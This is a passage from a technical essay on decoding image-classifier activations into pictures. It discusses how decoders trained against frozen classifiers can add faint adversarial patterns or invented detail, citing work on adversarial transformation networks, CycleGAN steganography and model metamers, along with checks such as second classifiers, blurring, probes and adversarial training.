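This change is a scaled copy of the classifier's weights. When the weights pick out the stroke of a Q, the decoder draws a stroke. But suppose the image is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and the score has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 on each of its 150,528 pixel values, arranged like noise. If the expected pre-image scores 5 too low for the right class, the correction that adds the least squared error changes each pixel value by about 0.0033, less than one step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The total squared error is 1.7. Sharpening a blurred part of the object by changing 300 pixel values by 0.3 each would add 27.

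Gradient descent finds such a pattern easily, because the gradient that reaches the decoded image's pixels is a multiple of w. The classifier is frozen, so training cannot make it less sensitive to the pattern. In a deep network the best direction differs from image to image, so the decoder has to learn which pattern to produce for each activation.

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, showed that a network can learn to do something similar. They trained autoencoders on squared pixel error plus a term computed through a frozen classifier of handwritten digits. Unlike a consistency term, this term aimed for a wrong class. Its target was the classifier's own output, altered to put a chosen wrong digit first. In one configuration, the classifier gave the chosen digit for 82.5 per cent of the new images, although most of the digits kept their shape. The rate was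 between 7.7 and 28.9 per cent for four other classifiers, including 15.7 per cent for one that differed from the one used in training only in its random starting weights.

On ImageNet photographs, the autoencoders often replaced fine detail with small patterns that made the network choose the wrong class. In one case, a few orange dots on a dog's face made it label the picture a volcano. Baluja and Fischer suggest that the patterns collect around edges because the autoencoder reproduces edges badly anyway. But a pattern unrelated to the existing error adds the same amount of squared error wherever it is, so the classifier's sensitivity to edges may be a better explanation.

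A consistency term can produce patterns that also help other networks classify the image. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*, trained networks to enlarge, denoise or repair photographs, adding a classification loss computed through a fixed classifier. When ResNet-18 was the classifier for enlargement, its accuracy on the enlarged photographs rose from 52.6 to 61.8 per cent. Four other classifiers, not used in training, gained 6.9 to 8.0 percentage points. Training the enlargement network to match ResNet-18's output on the original photograph, instead of the true label, raised ResNet-18's accuracy by nearly as much.

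The gains carried over to classes absent from training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues explain this by showing that different classifiers have similar decision boundaries, especially along the direction in which the added loss moves an image. Their networks also had an easier task than a decoder of late activations, because a small or noisy photograph still shows much of the object. Restoring the object could lower both the pixel loss and the classification loss. ClaDec at α = 1 is at the opposite extreme, with no pixel loss, and people cannot recognise its images.

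### Matching activations without a recognisable picture

Feature matching can succeed on equally strange images. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studies model metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at one stage of a network but may look completely different from it.

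Starting from white noise, they ran 24,000 steps of a search like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but without the term that favours natural images. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's much better than those of random image pairs match each other.

The 400 photographs came from 16 everyday categories, such as bears, clocks and ovens. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category. They could usually recognise metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the photographs. Participants' accuracy fell almost to the 6 per cent expected from guessing for metamers from the latest stages of all ten standard image networks in the main experiments. The networks still recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the photographs.

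An image can have a very low re-encoding error and the right label, and still look like noise to a person. A trained decoder need not produce such images, because it has learned from photographs and the pixel loss keeps its output closer to the original. When Feather and colleagues added Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to their search for metamers, people recognised more of the resulting images, though still far fewer than natural images.

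### Signals hidden in normal-looking pictures

An image can also look ordinary while containing a signal that people miss. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports this in a system that translates between two kinds of image. One network, F, turns an aerial photograph into a street map, and another, G, turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards F for maps that look real, and rewards both networks when the final photograph matches the original.

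One aerial photograph reconstructed from a generated street map reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the map showed that area as solid grey. A street map leaves out most of what an aerial photograph shows, so the reconstruction should have lost much of the detail. Increasing the contrast of the generated maps revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

To find out how the maps stored this information, Chu and colleagues added noise to them. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness levels, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did. Compressing the maps as JPEGs destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly between neighbouring pixels had little effect. Most of the hidden information must therefore lie in faint, fine-grained patterns.

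Chu and colleagues compare this training to a continual adversarial attack by F on G. Because G was also learning, it became easier to steer with small changes to the map. Unlike a frozen classifier, the classifier in a DecNN can adapt to its decoder in this way. Chu and colleagues advise checking perceptual losses for the same problem, even though the comparison network in such a loss is usually fixed.

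### Plausible detail that the activation does not contain

A decoder that samples from p(x | h), the distribution of images that share the activation h, preserves the class and avoids the blur that comes from averaging those images. But h may be equally consistent with other images that show different details.

In the example where h does not specify whether a mark is on the left or the right, a sampling decoder draws a sharp mark on one side. Someone who sees only that picture could easily conclude that h encodes the side. The expected pre-image, with a faint mark on each side, would at least show the ambiguity.

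Drawing more samples from the same activation reveals it too. Each sample has an even chance of showing the mark on the left, so five samples all agree only one time in 16. More generally, for two independent samples X₁ and X₂ from p(x | h),

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X_1 - X_2\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid h]\rVert^2 \mid h\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error that even an ideal decoder cannot avoid for this activation. Two samples of the mark are identical half the time and differ by 2m the other half, where m is the number of pixels in the mark. The average difference is therefore m, and half of that is 0.5m, as before. Computing the same quantity for each pixel gives a map of the areas that h leaves undetermined.

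Disagreement between samples is more informative than agreement. Suppose h contains no colour information, but 95 per cent of the photographs consistent with it have a blue sky. Ten samples will then all show a blue sky about 60 per cent of the time. A generator's output may also not vary with its random input, in which case every sample shows the same invented detail.

Drawing repeated samples from a decoder trained on pixel error doesn't help, because under the Gaussian model behind the pixel loss, each draw only adds independent noise to the same decoded image. The samples would never show the mark clearly on the left in one picture and on the right in another. Wu and colleagues, however, describe drawing from their decoder as approximate sampling from S(h).

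### Other classifiers, blur and human viewers

A second, independently trained classifier can detect many patterns that affect only the first. It would have rejected most of Baluja and Fischer's altered digits. This check is less reliable if the decoder was trained with several classifiers. When Baluja and Fischer trained an autoencoder against three, its success rate at fooling two unseen classifiers rose from 15.7 and 28.9 per cent to 34.7 and 64.1 per cent.

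The second classifier may also disagree because the network under study misclassified the original image. If that network labels a sandal as a sneaker, the second classifier may still label the decoded image as a sandal, even when the image preserves the network's prediction. The comparison is clearest on images whose originals both classifiers labeled the same way. Even then, a second classifier is little help in detecting detail the decoder invented, because such detail usually affects both networks' predictions in similar ways.

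Adding noise or blur to a decoded image tests whether its predicted class depends on a fragile pattern. A fair test does the same to the original images, since their predicted class can change too. Noise alone can miss an adversarial pattern. In the linear example, noise of 3/256 per pixel value typically changes the score by only 0.05, whereas the pattern added 5. Blur is more effective if neighbouring weights have opposite signs, because averaging neighbouring pixels then removes the pattern.

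*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses a similar idea to remove hidden signals from CycleGAN's pictures of cell nuclei. It adds a filter that removes the highest spatial frequencies, and reports that networks trained on the filtered pictures were better at outlining nuclei. But blurring leaves coarse patterns in place and can remove real detail, so if a decoded image changes class when blurred, its class may have depended on a real texture.

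Asking people to name what they see catches images like the late-stage metamers. This requires a controlled experiment, because Feather and colleagues found that informal inspection revealed the largest effects but did not reliably predict experimental results. They also note that with only 16 categories to choose from, people can score above chance even on severely distorted images. The naming test does not catch a normal-looking picture with a hidden signal or one with convincing invented detail.

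### Editing and probing the activation

A researcher can test a particular detail, such as a hat on a decoded face, by editing h. They change the part of h thought to encode hats and decode the edited activation. They can also pass it through the classifier's remaining layers to get a new prediction that doesn't depend on the decoder. The table lists the possible results.

| Hat in the decoded image | Network's prediction | Likely explanation |
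|---|---|---|
| disappears | changes | The picture shows something that affects the prediction |
| disappears | stays the same | The activation encodes the hat, but this prediction does not depend on it |
| stays | changes | The edit affected something that the picture does not show |
| stays | stays the same | The edit missed the hat's encoding, or the decoder invented the hat |

The researcher should then run the new decoded image through the whole classifier. If the predicted label differs from the one the classifier gives when it continues from the edited activation, the image does not reflect the edit. None of these results is conclusive, because an edit may change several features at once or create an activation that no real image produces.

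Chu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when editing CycleGAN's maps. They painted a tree into an aerial photograph at two places and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees. When they added one of the changes to a different map, the reconstruction did not always contain a tree and sometimes had artefacts.

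A probe can test a detail without editing anything. If several kinds of probe cannot predict from h which side a mark is on, a decoder that draws it on the left is probably guessing. Wu and colleagues used a probe to check whether their decoder was producing adversarial patterns. They wanted a network to detect beards in CelebA photographs without using information about baldness. They passed the decoded images to a pretrained baldness classifier and added a loss term that pushed the classifier's output towards equal probabilities for bald and not bald.

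Wu and colleagues scored the beard detector by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of beards that it finds. F1 was 0.461 for bald people and 0.501 for others, compared with 0.338 and 0.438 for a standard network. The detector therefore scored higher for both groups, and the gap between them was 0.040 instead of 0.100. But the decoder might have met the new requirement by adding patterns that confused the baldness classifier while the network continued to use baldness. The researchers call this explanation unsatisfying but plausible.

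To test it, they froze the trained network and fitted a small linear probe to its last hidden layer to predict baldness.

| Network | F1 of the baldness probe |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 |
| Recursive DecNN without the baldness term | 0.371 |
| Recursive DecNN with the baldness term | 0.108 |

The drop is good evidence that training changed the activations as well as the pictures. But a linear probe can miss information, and earlier layers may still encode baldness. Training a new baldness classifier on the decoded images would test the pictures directly.

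The result also depends on joint training. If Wu and colleagues had frozen the beard detector before adding the term, its activations could not have changed. The decoder could then have satisfied the term only by removing visible signs of baldness or by altering them so that the baldness classifier no longer detected them, and a probe on the activations could not have shown which had happened.

### Decoding networks that resist adversarial changes

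Another approach is to make the faint patterns less effective through adversarial training. Each training step searches for a small change to the image that raises the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the altered image, which makes it harder to fool with small changes. If this resistance extended to decoded images, a decoder would have to change the picture more visibly to correct a wrong class.

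In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021), Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues trained the same type of decoder on activations from standard and adversarially trained classifiers. All the decoders in the table used a pixel loss and a feature-matching term, and the AlexNet decoders also used an adversarial term. A gain of 3 decibels (dB) in PSNR corresponds to roughly half the MSE.

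| Classifier | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust | PSNR, standard | PSNR, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 53.7% | 39.8% | 13.1 dB | 15.5 dB |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 48.7% | 18.4 dB | 21.1 dB |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 89.4% | 17.4 dB | 22.1 dB |

Images decoded from the robust networks' activations were more faithful in every case. In a separate AlexNet comparison with pixel loss alone, the gain was still 2.3 dB. A reduction in adversarial patterns cannot explain this gain, because the decoder's loss did not include the network's response. The robust activations may contain more of the image or be easier to decode. These scores measure resemblance to the original, so they do not show whether the added terms still produce misleading patterns.

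Feather and colleagues tested legibility more directly. Both people and other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks significantly more often than metamers from standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. Metamers from late stages were still not fully recognisable, and adversarially trained networks that resisted attack better did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers.

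Matching several networks at once can also help. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) optimises an image against a group of models, switching models every few steps. It reports natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers, whereas metamers of single networks stayed unrecognisable. The images tend to show properties that the whole group responds to and may omit properties that only one model uses.

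Decoding a robust network has a similar limitation, because the images explain that network rather than the standard one. The standard VGG-16 is 16.3 percentage points more accurate than the robust version, so the two must assign different classes to at least 16.3 per cent of the test images. An image that explains the robust network's decision may therefore explain the standard network's decision poorly, even when both choose the same class.

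### When people cannot read what the network uses

These checks and remedies tend to favour images that people can understand, but an ordinary network may use patterns that people cannot interpret. Removing them from the decoded image would make it easier to understand but less faithful to the network.

Feather and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Across 219 stages of different image networks, the metamers that people failed to recognise were mostly ones that other networks also failed to recognise. The researchers conclude that each network is insensitive to its own particular set of changes. They left natural-image priors out of their main experiments because such priors make the results look better and can conceal how much a network differs from human perception. A second classifier's failure to recognise a decoded image may likewise reflect a real difference between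 the two networks.

However, a network can respond to a pattern that played no part in its decision about a particular photograph. In the linear example, the decoder used a faint pattern to add 5 to the score, but the network may have assigned the original photograph to the same class because of the object's shape. Removing the finest detail from both images can help show whether the original classification depended on such a pattern. If the original keeps its class and the decoded image loses it, the decoder has probably added a pattern that was not needed to classify the original. If both lose it, the network may rely on fine detail, in which case a smooth, readable picture could leave out the feature that decided the class. But the filtered images may also be too unfamiliar for the network to classify.
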